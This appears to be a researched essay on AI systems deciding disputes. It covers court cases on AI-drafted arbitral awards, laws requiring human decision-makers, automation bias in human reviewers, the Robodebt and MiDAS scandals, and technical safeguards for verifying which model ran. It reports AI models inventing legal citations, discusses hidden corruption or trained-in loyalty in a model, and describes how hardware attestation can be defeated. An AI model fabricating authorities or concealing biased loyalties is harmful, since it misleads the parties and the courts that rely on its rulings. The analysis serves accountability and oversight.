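Nobody can rule out bias in a human judge either. The federal judges who were harsher on an unrepentant officer never mentioned sympathy in their reasons. Testers can easily give a model the same case again with different names, which they can't do with a judge who remembers the first version. Ordinary prejudice should therefore be easier to measure in an AI enforcer, if its operator allows the test.

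Deliberate corruption is usually easier to trace in a person than in an AI, because investigators can follow payments and question the people involved. Many judges and arbitrators must disclose ties such as relatives, former clients and investments, and a concealed tie can be a ground for annulling an award. In 2009 federal prosecutors charged two judges in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, over more than $2 million in secret payments connected with private juvenile detention centres.

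A person who corrupts a model may leave the same kinds of evidence, and a prosecutor could question the developer's staff and read its emails. But the bribe might go to one engineer the parties have never heard of, at a company that isn't part of their case. If the loyalty arose in training without anyone intending it, the prosecutor would have nobody to question.

Investigators can also compare a corrupt judge with honest colleagues. The congressional staff noticed the problem at the National Arbitration Forum because some arbitrators dismissed claims that others granted in full. If a single model had decided all 230 claims in the creditor's favour, the staff would have had no dismissals to make them suspicious.

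## When does the law entitle a person to a human decision?

A customer who can't inspect a model may want a person to decide her case. Whether she can insist on one depends on where she lives and what she signed. Arbitration law generally entitles her to the decision-maker she agreed to, and a few statutes require a human regardless of the contract. But if the arbitrator met these requirements and followed the right procedure, courts will usually let the award stand even if the arbitrator got the law wrong.

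### The Quebec award that cited invented cases

The Osman health centre in Montreal houses adults who need care. It signed two agreements with the public health authority in August 2019, but its first resident did not arrive until July 2022. Osman claimed about 1,225,000 Canadian dollars for the time in between, when it had received nothing.

The contract gave Osman 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. The authority refused to pay in November 2021, and ARIHQ, the association that represents Osman, sent the notice in August 2024. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard both sides for half a day on whether the notice was too late. He dismissed the claim in August 2025.

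The arbitrator's reasoning relied on one article and four decisions. The other citations in his award appeared only in its summary of the parties' arguments. According to the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), nobody could find the article and none of the four decisions existed. Three were supposed court rulings whose reference numbers led to unrelated cases. The fourth was a supposed arbitration award about a 30-day deadline in a contract, and the closest real match was a labour tribunal's ruling about a 30-day deadline in a statute.

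ARIHQ and Osman first argued that the 90-day clause was illegal, because Quebec law forbids contracts from changing the normal three-year limit for bringing a claim. Judge Martin Sheehan rejected this argument. He held that a court can't annul an award for an error of law, even an error about a rule that contracts can't override. He also noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a 120-day notice clause in a construction contract. That decision supported a result much like Jeanniot's, although the cases Jeanniot had cited didn't exist.

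Their second argument succeeded. Parties who choose an arbitrator, in this case from a list of ten names, are entitled to that person's own decision. Sheehan added that writing the reasons often exposes a mistaken first impression, that arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret, and that the public would lose confidence in arbitrators who handed their work to others. Arbitrators may use research assistants, clerks and translators, and may consult colleagues, but must stay responsible for the reasoning.

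Sheehan inferred from the false authorities that Jeanniot had used AI, though no expert had testified to this. He concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his decision. Sheehan annulled the award on 22 April 2026 and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

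Sheehan annulled the award because the breach of procedure was serious and had probably affected the result. As the law firm Gowling WLG explains, an award could survive if the breach could not reasonably have changed the outcome. Sheehan agreed with the health authority that the use of AI was not enough by itself, since Quebec's code does not list it as a ground for annulment.

Sheehan's inference is open to doubt. The false citations show that Jeanniot didn't check his authorities, but not that a model chose the winner. He could have decided the case himself and then asked a model for supporting cases. Sheehan's point about writing reasons partly answers this objection, because looking for real cases might have changed Jeanniot's mind. But he might also have found the 120-day case and become more confident. Osman could lose again before the new arbitrator.

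### LaPaglia v. Valve

In January 2025, John LaPaglia lost an arbitration against Valve, the company behind the Steam video game store. He asked a federal court in California to annul the award, partly because the arbitrator had combined LaPaglia's claims with other people's without consent, and partly because the arbitrator had allegedly let AI do his job.

SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* lists the evidence for LaPaglia's claim about the arbitrator's use of AI. The award contained statements about the games industry that were not in the record, for example about the gaming platform Roblox. The arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before a trip. He issued the 29-page award 15 days after the final brief, over the holidays. LaPaglia's side also asked ChatGPT whether AI had written the award, and it answered that this was likely. The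 Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog written mostly by law professors, called the claim "iffy", partly because it relied on ChatGPT's answer.

In December 2025, the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition to vacate an arbitration award in *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025) without deciding whether the arbitrator had used AI. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains that the Federal Arbitration Act does not by itself let federal courts hear such petitions. The petitioner needs another basis, such as a dispute between citizens of different states over more than $75,000. LaPaglia's dispute fell short of that amount. Most people with small claims would have to try a state court for the same reason, and those are the claims that companies are most likely to give to an AI.

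The evidence of AI use was also weak. Two pages a day is not suspiciously fast, and an arbitrator could have added a remark about Roblox from general knowledge. LaPaglia identified no invented cases, and little else that a hurried human could not have written.

### What a court is allowed to check

Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court can annul an award on four grounds:

1. Someone obtained it by corruption, fraud or other undue means.
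2. An arbitrator was evidently partial or corrupt.
3. The arbitrators misbehaved in a way that harmed a party's rights, for example by refusing to hear important evidence.
4. The arbitrators exceeded their powers, or carried them out so badly that they made no definite, final award.

An ordinary mistake is not one of the Federal Arbitration Act's grounds for overturning an award. The Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (2008) described review as "extraordinarily narrow" and noted that an award can stand despite a mistake of fact or law. In the same year, the US Supreme Court held that parties can't add grounds to the Act's list by contract. A customer therefore can't agree to AI arbitration on condition that a federal court checks the model's legal reasoning under the Act.

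The New York Convention does a different job. It lets a court in one country refuse to enforce an award made in another, while the award itself remains in existence. The court can refuse if:

- the arbitration agreement was invalid;
- the loser had no notice or no chance to present a case;
- the award went beyond what the parties had submitted;
- the tribunal or the procedure was not what they had agreed;
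- the award is not yet binding, or a court in its home country has annulled or suspended it;
- the law does not allow arbitration of that subject; or
- enforcement would violate the country's public policy.

Sheehan's judgment may influence courts elsewhere because the ground he used closely matches the Convention's fourth ground, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*. Most courts also require the defect to have been substantial or to have affected the award. American courts may be harder to convince. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that he doubted a single invented citation would be enough.

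### Two awards that would test the law

Suppose the owner and the contractor in the leaking roof dispute name an AI model as their arbitrator. The model awards the contractor $40,000, no human signs the award, and the owner refuses to pay.

In the United States, the owner can't easily argue that the model exceeded its powers, because the contract gave it those powers. Amy Schmitz doubts that courts would enforce a model's award, but she also told Bloomberg Government that the 1925 Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. The owner's better argument is that an arbitrator has to be a person, so there is no award to enforce, though the Act does not define "arbitrator".

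Elsewhere the contractor may lose simply because the signature is missing. Many countries base their arbitration law on a United Nations model law that requires arbitrators to sign their awards. A human signs Arbitrus.ai's awards, which would meet this requirement, but a court that followed Sheehan would still want to know who did the reasoning.

If the model's decision did not count as an award, the contractor would not necessarily be left with nothing. She could sue on the contract and argue that both sides had promised to accept the model's answer, as companies sometimes promise to accept a valuer's price. And if the $40,000 was already in an escrow contract that paid out according to the model's decision, she would have the money, and the owner would need to find a court that could make her return it.

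Suppose a human arbitrator signs a draft written by a model. The cases it cites are all real, but it puts the burden of proof on the wrong party. The law required the owner to prove that the contractor's work caused the leak, and the draft instead requires the contractor to prove that the design caused it. Neither can prove the cause, so the contractor loses.

This is a worse injustice than Osman may have suffered, and she probably has no remedy. Putting the burden of proof on the wrong party is an error of law, which is not a ground for annulment in Quebec or under the Federal Arbitration Act, or for refusal under the Convention. She might succeed if she could prove that the arbitrator adopted the draft without thinking about it, but the evidence would be in his drafts and deliberations, which are secret. Sheehan relied on that secrecy to forbid delegation, and it also makes delegation very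 hard to prove.

She would be better off if a state judge had signed the same draft, because an appeal court can normally correct a judge's error of law. The choice between arbitration and court therefore matters more when an AI may write the decision.

### Why invented citations get caught

Anyone with a legal database can check in a few minutes whether a cited case exists. The losing party has a strong motive to check, and the answer is yes or no. But it takes a lawyer to notice that a decision put the burden of proof on the wrong party, and another lawyer may argue that the decision was correct.

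The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) cites a researcher's list of 1,641 legal decisions involving AI-invented content, most often false citations. The list can include only inventions that somebody noticed, and nobody has a comparable count of rulings in which a model cited real cases but misapplied them. After the Quebec judgment, Law360 asked how anyone would detect excessive reliance on AI if there were no invented cases.

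Courts have continued to react to visible AI errors. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* reports that on 2 July 2026 India's Supreme Court condemned two company law tribunals for relying on material invented by AI "as if it were a precedent". Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026) reports that practitioners expect AI to lead to more challenges to arbitration awards.

Similar challenges may not keep succeeding. An arbitrator can use software to confirm that every cited case exists before signing, and better models invent fewer cases. Either change would remove the kind of evidence on which the Quebec challenge succeeded, without making arbitrators any more likely to think for themselves.

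### Statutes that require a human

France's code of civil procedure allows only a natural person to serve as an arbitrator in a domestic case. If the parties name a company, it can only organize the arbitration. The Netherlands, Spain and Portugal also require natural persons. These rules were aimed at companies, but their wording excludes software too. The French requirement does not extend to international arbitrations held in France, which make up a large part of the country's arbitration business. A separate French law forbids online arbitration services from relying solely on automated processing of personal data. Services that use such processing must tell the parties and get their express consent.

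California has gone further by regulating how human arbitrators use AI. SB 574 passed the Assembly 75–0 and the Senate 40–0, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026). It became law on 30 September 2026 and should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for new California statutes. CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) reproduces the text, which forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. Arbitrators who want to rely on AI-generated information from outside the record must tell the parties first and, as far as practical, let them comment.

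"Any part" could cover a great deal, including AI summaries of the parties' submissions, which 66% of respondents supported in a 2025 survey by the law firm White & Case, cited in *Beyond the Courtroom*. A summary that leaves out the contractor's best point may decide her case. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys* (2026) concluded that an earlier version of the bill would have kept the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator out of California cases. The association opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. The final law dropped several more detailed prohibitions but kept the central one, and it makes no exception for parties who consent.

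The California law has three weaknesses:

- It forbids an arbitrator to delegate, but does not expressly require the arbitrator to be human. Parties who name a model as their arbitrator could argue that nobody has delegated anything.
- The new section on arbitrators sets no penalty and does not make a breach a ground for annulment.
- Federal law may override it. Horton told Bloomberg Government that a categorical state ban would face this problem, because the Supreme Court does not let states interfere with the fundamental attributes of arbitration.

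An earlier version of SB 574 would also have required California judges to disclose whether they had relied on generative AI for a ruling. The legislature removed that requirement and instead told the body that sets court rules to revisit its AI standard. Meanwhile, the Los Angeles County Superior Court was testing an AI clerk for judges, built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Californians therefore have a clearer right to a decision made by the arbitrator than to know whether AI helped write a judge's ruling.

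Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes such decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

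For most customers, Article 22 is therefore a right to call in a human after the decision. It protects only individuals, so a contractor who trades through a company can't use it. Adding a human signature may not take a decision outside Article 22, even though the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision when lenders drew heavily on it. A customer could argue by analogy that a model's draft was the real decision if the arbitrator usually signed whatever it produced, but she would have to find out how often he did.

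The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than giving each party a right to a human decision. It treats AI as high-risk if it helps judicial authorities interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, or if it is used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. Such systems must meet requirements on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act's preamble says a human must make the final decision, but a preamble guides interpretation and creates no duty by itself. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

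India's Supreme Court published draft rules for AI in courts on 3 June 2026. They would keep AI "strictly subservient to human judgment" and hold the human decision-maker solely accountable. *Beyond the Courtroom* advises against copying the rules wholesale for arbitration, where lawyers, parties and arbitrators use AI for different purposes. It also warns that confidentiality in arbitration may hide misuse completely.

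| Rule | What it requires | Can the parties agree otherwise? |
|---|---|---|
| French law, domestic arbitration | A natural person as arbitrator | No |
| California's SB 574 | An arbitrator who delegates no part of the decision to generative AI | The text makes no exception |
| Article 22, EU data protection | No solely automated decision with serious effects, subject to exceptions | Yes, but the person can still call in a human |
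| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Human oversight of AI that helps to decide cases | No |
| India's draft rules | Human control of court decisions | They cover courts, not private arbitration |

### Is a human judge worth a right?

One argument for a right to a human decision is about dignity. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that a judge should be someone who could one day be a defendant. A human judge can lose a home or go to prison, and so knows what such an order means to the person who receives it. A model can't suffer those losses, even if it can describe them accurately.

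Supporters also argue that human judges are accountable, because the public can question, discipline or remove them. A model has no career to lose if it rules badly. Its developer and operator do have something to lose, but the card customer in the previous section would struggle to connect either of them to her ruling.

For a third argument, Sheehan cited the maxim that whoever decides must hear, which means that telling your story to one person does little good if somebody else decides. He also thought computer programs were too rigid for decisions that call for discretion. That criticism fits eBay's strike-counting software better than it fits current language models, which can weigh a person's circumstances.

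Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, was unconvinced by the case for a right to a human decision and suggested in 2020 that a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" might serve people better. Eugene Volokh, who founded the blog that covered LaPaglia's case, argued in 2019 that we should accept an AI judge if its written opinions persuade readers as well as human judges' opinions do. His test has a serious flaw in disputes like the roof case, because an opinion that put the burden of proof on the wrong party would pass if it were persuasive. Huq's standard is better, but a litigant can't tell whether a model meets it.

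The most practical objection to a right to a human hearing is that it protects few people if hearings are slow or unaffordable, as they already are for many small money claims. This objection is much weaker in cases about prison, eviction or child custody, where the loss is serious enough to justify the cost of a judge and the state usually has to provide one anyway.

For small claims, a right to a human decision after the AI has ruled would preserve most of the savings, since many people would accept the AI's ruling. Article 22 of the GDPR comes close to this. But companies must not be able to have people waive the right by contract before they see the ruling, or it will disappear from the contracts in which they most need it.

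### How fair people find an AI hearing

Experiments suggest that people prefer human judges, but not always for the reasons philosophers give. In *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (2023), Gizem Yalcin and colleagues report two experiments with 1,822 participants. Participants recognized that an algorithm would be faster and cheaper, but they trusted a human judge more and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide the case. Their trust in the algorithm was especially low in emotionally complex cases.

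Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that people rated human proceedings as fairer than AI ones. The gap shrank when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and made its decisions easier to understand. People seemed to prefer human judges largely because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough. If so, the preference could fade as people get used to capable models, but an objection based on dignity would remain.

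Participants in both studies judged hypothetical cases with none of their own money at stake, and they answered before most people had much experience with current AI. The results are therefore a better guide to first reactions than to how people feel after losing a real claim.

A model can easily provide both of the features that narrowed the gap. It can listen for as long as the customer wants to talk, and it can explain any ruling clearly, including one that its operator has biased against her. She may well find that hearing fairer than ten minutes with a tired human judge, and so not realize that she should have asked for one.

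## Does human review catch an AI enforcer's mistakes?

People can check an AI enforcer's work in two ways. A signer reviews every decision before it takes effect, as the human arbitrator does with the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator. An appeal reviewer sees only the decisions that somebody contests. Mistakes can get through because the signer doesn't notice them, or because nobody contests the decision and it never reaches an appeal reviewer.

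### When a person signs everything

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's answer instead of checking it. Green describes two forms in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021): people follow a machine's advice despite evidence against it, or they overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. An arbitrator might sign an AI-drafted award despite a genuine inspection report that contradicts it, or never think of a defence that the draft leaves out.

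*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit groups in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group worked alone and got 49% right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers controlled how many were wrong. On questions that the control group found easy, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds, even though most of these caseworkers would probably have answered correctly without it.

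The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and the researchers found no significant change in agreement as the chatbot got better or worse. This hurt the caseworkers even when 96–100% of the suggestions were correct. They got only 76% of the questions right, much worse than if they had copied every answer.

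An arbitrator with a real case and a law library should do better than the caseworkers did, because the researchers had asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, and 37% of them failed an attention check. But a reviewer with a long queue of decisions to sign may not pay full attention either.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers had a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct, so the difficulty of the task can't explain the results. The work deserved either an 8 or a 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had.

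When the original mark was too low, the teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.39 points if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. (In the researchers' regression, the remaining error was an estimated 22% larger with the AI label.) When the original mark was too high, the label made no significant difference. The teachers therefore left about half of a three-point error in place under either label, but students who deserved a higher mark fared somewhat worse under the AI label. If officials behave the same way, a wrongful penalty is more likely to survive review when it comes from an AI than when it comes from a colleague.

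Reviewers are no more likely to reject AI advice when it is biased. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased.

Judges seem to defer less. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. They concluded that the software has had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override it.

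Overriding an algorithm is useful only if the judge is right, which is unusually easy to measure in bail cases because researchers can later see whether a released defendant missed court or was arrested again. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares judges in a large American city, where cases were assigned more or less at random, with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of such misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

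A recommendation can also change the consequences a judge faces for a mistake. Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, perhaps because a judge who followed one had less to fear if the defendant reoffended. An arbitrator who signs a model's draft could feel similarly protected.

### Green's case against mandatory oversight

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies call for. The policies then do harm, because they reassure governments that flawed software is safe to adopt, and they shift the blame from the leaders who bought it to the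 employee who approved its output.

Police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers had been careless, but the chief had chosen to give them the system.

*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026) reports an experiment in which 264 participants rated a legal decision as less fair if they thought an AI had made it, but rated a decision by a human and an AI together about as fair as a purely human one. They had no information about whether the human had caught any mistakes. Courts can also publish AI-written rulings without the usual review. In July 2025, the court of Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, published a faulty ruling that his staff had used AI to write. Wingate admitted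 that it was an early draft that had skipped the standard review, according to Legal Insurrection's *Judges Admit Staff Used AI in Error Filled Court Orders*.

Green's argument is harder to apply to AI arbitrators because much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as risk scores, which give a reviewer little to check. A draft award cites documents and cases that an arbitrator can look up. Green replies in part that explanations often make people trust wrong advice more. Even so, an arbitrator who opens a cited inspection report can discover that the draft misquotes it.

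Green would keep human review but require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval, before it uses the software. For legal AI, that evidence is mostly missing. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, examined the New York courts' rules and guidelines on AI and found that they call for error rates and lists of uses to avoid, neither of which exists. Lawyers there must check AI's work without knowing how often it fails or how easy the failures are to spot.

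### What makes a reviewer useful

The 10% of bail judges who outperformed the algorithm did so by using relevant information that it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight than other judges to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances. This suggests that human review will help less in documents-only arbitration, where the model has all the information the arbitrator has. An arbitrator who relies on the model's summaries has even less information than the model.

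Reviewers also do better if they reach a preliminary decision before seeing the machine's answer, one of the more promising methods that Green lists. An arbitrator who has written down "the owner hasn't proved the contractor caused the leak" will notice when the draft puts the burden on the contractor. The AI Arbitrator's workflow has no such step, and adding one would use up much of the time the tool saves.

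Warnings can help too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments set in medicine in which telling people about AI's errors and biases reduced its influence on them. Gosciak and colleagues caution that warnings may also make people distrust correct advice. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants put less effort into checking facts when the AI seemed sure. Language models tend to write confidently, even when they are wrong.

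The largest trial with working judges gives some reason for optimism. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. The first received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second received JudgeGPT with only a general course on law and technology, and the third received only the course. Courts with a typical share of judges from the first group resolved 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly.

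Training steered the judges toward using the AI for tasks such as improving a text, and away from open legal questions whose answers are hard to verify. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that about a fifth of requests still asked the tool to evaluate a decision or draft reasoning. The experiment did not test whether judges would catch planted errors, and a drop in appeals is only indirect evidence of good decisions. The results do suggest that judges can work faster with AI without an obvious loss of quality if they are taught which tasks to do themselves.

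### When a person hears only appeals

Suppose an AI enforcer decides 100,000 disputes a year and gets 3% of them, or 3,000, wrong. If one in five of the wronged parties appeals, a person reviews 600 of the mistakes. The other 2,400 stand, no matter how good the reviewer is.

Reading every case instead would take 16,667 hours at ten minutes each, or about ten people working full time. If they never erred, they would fix all 3,000 mistakes. But suppose reviewers catch 60% of wrong decisions and reverse 2% of right ones, and that 3% of the people who deserved to lose still file an appeal.

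| | A person signs every decision | A person hears appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Cases read | 100,000 | 3,510 |
| Hours, at ten minutes a case | 16,667 | 585 |
| Wrong decisions fixed | 1,800 | 360 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 1,940 | 58 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 3,140 | 2,698 |

The signers leave more mistakes than they started with, because 97% of the decisions they read were already right and even a low rate of bad overrides adds many errors. If they overrode only 0.5% of the right decisions, they would finish with 1,685 mistakes, far fewer than the appeal system leaves. The evidence on caseworkers and bail judges gives little reason to expect so few bad overrides. Appeal reviewers can be less accurate and still fix more mistakes than they add, since a larger share of their cases are wrong. They also have an appellant to point out possible errors, which should help them catch more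 than 60% of the mistakes.

Appeals depend on people bringing them. Suppose a fee deters half of the 600, leaving 300. If a third of those people miss a short deadline, 200 remain. If the reasons given are so vague that half of the remainder never realize anything went wrong, only 100 mistakes reach a person and 2,900 stand.

These obstacles reinforce one another. If a customer lost a $60 dispute and thinks she has a 50% chance of winning an appeal, it is worth paying up to $30 to bring one. If she can't tell from the ruling whether it was wrong, she can only go by the overall odds. In this example, 600 of 3,510 appeals are justified, or 17%, so a fee of more than about $10 would deter her.

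An operator may also mistake a lack of appeals for accuracy. If reviewers reversed all 600 mistakes that reached them, they would reverse 0.6% of decisions. The fee, the deadline and the vague reasons would cut that to 0.1%, so the enforcer would appear to make one-sixth as many mistakes, although it made the same 3,000 in both cases.

Unequal appeal rates can make outcomes unfair even when the model is unbiased. Suppose half of the 3,000 mistakes hurt customers and half hurt companies. Suppose also that companies appeal 80% of the mistakes that hurt them, because they can reuse a template, while customers appeal 20%. If the reviewers are always right, 300 mistakes against companies and 1,200 against customers remain.

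### Robodebt

Two governments have already run automated enforcers on this scale. Both relied on simple formulas rather than language models, and the formulas turned out to be wrong.

In 2015, Australia introduced a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Software averaged a person's annual income from tax records over the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits. A mismatch could become a debt unless the recipient disproved it. A lawyer told the Law Society Journal that this shifted the burden of proof from the agency to the recipient.

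Averaging fails for anyone with uneven income. A student who earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then nothing while on benefits, averages $1,000 a fortnight. The software would treat her as having hidden $1,000 in every fortnight when she truthfully reported no income.

*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a public inquiry, estimates that the scheme raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The scheme pursued about 381,000 of them for almost 752 million dollars. The government later put the number of victims at more than 500,000, in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. These sources give no error rate for individual debts. The inquiry called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology", and in 2020 the government reduced to zero every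 debt based even partly on averaging.

By the end of 2016 the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism, but the government kept using averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the Australian regulator APRA. People who appealed often won, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected averaging. Those decisions helped only the people who had appealed, and the software kept applying the formula to everyone else. A Federal Court case eventually ended the practice, and a class action settlement followed in 2020.

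### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, it issued fraud findings without human backup and falsely accused about 20,000 people, as the agency acknowledged to Government Technology. Bridge Michigan later reported that 40,000 people had been wrongly flagged. The state reviewed some of the 53,633 fraud findings from that period and found that 93% of the ones it reviewed were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

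Another 28,000 findings had involved a human to some degree, so they roughly test how much human involvement helps. By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). That is much lower than the 93% reversal rate for findings made without human involvement, but still very high. The cases may have differed in other ways, and the agency reversed some findings because employers would not supply weekly wage records, so some of the people it cleared may not have been innocent.

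In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter, much as Robodebt averaged them over a year. A human reviewer who accepts the averaging rule will approve its results, even after checking the arithmetic carefully.

Appeals exposed the problem only for people who managed to file one. The state auditor found that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

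The agency stopped the fully automatic findings after 22 months, but it was still reviewing old cases almost four years after the system began. Pressure on the agency came from Steve Gray, an advocate for claimants who exposed the flaws and later ran the agency himself; from the US Department of Labor, which disallowed the averaging; and from Congressman Sander Levin, who demanded a review of every automatic finding.

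### What carries over to language models

A capable language model would probably not have made the averaging mistake if it had seen the student's payslips and been free to use them. It could also have asked her why her income varied. But an operator could instruct it to apply a bad formula, and it could repeat its own mistake, such as making customers prove they did not authorize a charge, just as widely.

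A model's tendency to misplace the burden of proof would be harder to find than the error in Robodebt. Anyone who learned how Robodebt worked could show with one student's payslips that it was wrong. The model's tendency wouldn't be written down anywhere, and each ruling would give different, plausible reasons.

In both scandals, the people who forced a correction had seen the same error in many cases or could challenge the rule itself. Advocates, auditors and courts could do this because the enforcer was a government agency. A private arbitrator's awards are usually confidential, so a customer who wins her appeal may never learn that the model made the same mistake in many other cases.

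## Which safeguards work if nobody can inspect the enforcer's motives?

People can protect themselves against an enforcer without knowing its motives, just as a bank counts the till every evening instead of judging each cashier's character. Each safeguard stops only some kinds of cheating, and most have little or no track record in real disputes.

### Fixing the model in advance

If a card company's contract says that an AI model will decide disputed charges, it should fix the model's version, instructions and randomness setting. The brand name alone is not enough, because replacing one version of Claude with the next moved ten of Lemon's 99 cases from the customer's side to the company's. The operator can publish a digital fingerprint of each of the three before any dispute begins. With each decision, the operator can also give both sides the exact file the model read, so the customer can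 check that it included her evidence. Ast and his co-authors, writing for Wolters Kluwer, suggest that the record of a case should identify the model and its version, as it now identifies the arbitrator.

These steps make it harder for an operator to secretly add a sentence about the burden of proof midway through the year. They also preserve any faults in the model and let the company rehearse against a model that doesn't change. The larger weakness is that an operator can publish the fingerprint of one model and run another.

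### Proving which model ran

Secure hardware can turn that promise into evidence. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how it works on current AI chips:

1. The hardware encrypts the program's memory, so that the machine's owner can't read or alter it.
2. At launch, the hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
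3. The customer's own software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the agreed one.

The measured software must in turn check the fingerprint of the model's files. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, found that this protection slowed well-configured systems by 1–3% on Nvidia's B200 chips, though common software ran 30–40% slower until they adjusted it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports a slowdown of 4–8% on the older H100.

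Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection holds, and someone with physical access can break it. SecurityWeek reports that researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the secret keys. With those keys, an attacker can also defeat Nvidia's protection and run AI software outside it. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD replied that physical attacks were out of scope and that it planned no fix. Customers therefore have to trust whoever guards the machine, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out. That is reasonable if a large cloud company with no stake in a $60 card charge runs the server, but not if the operator under suspicion keeps it on its own premises.

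A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on who holds the machine. The operator first publishes a commitment to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). With each answer it then supplies a mathematical proof that those weights produced it. In 2025 this looked hopeless for long texts. *DiFR* (2025) cited an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

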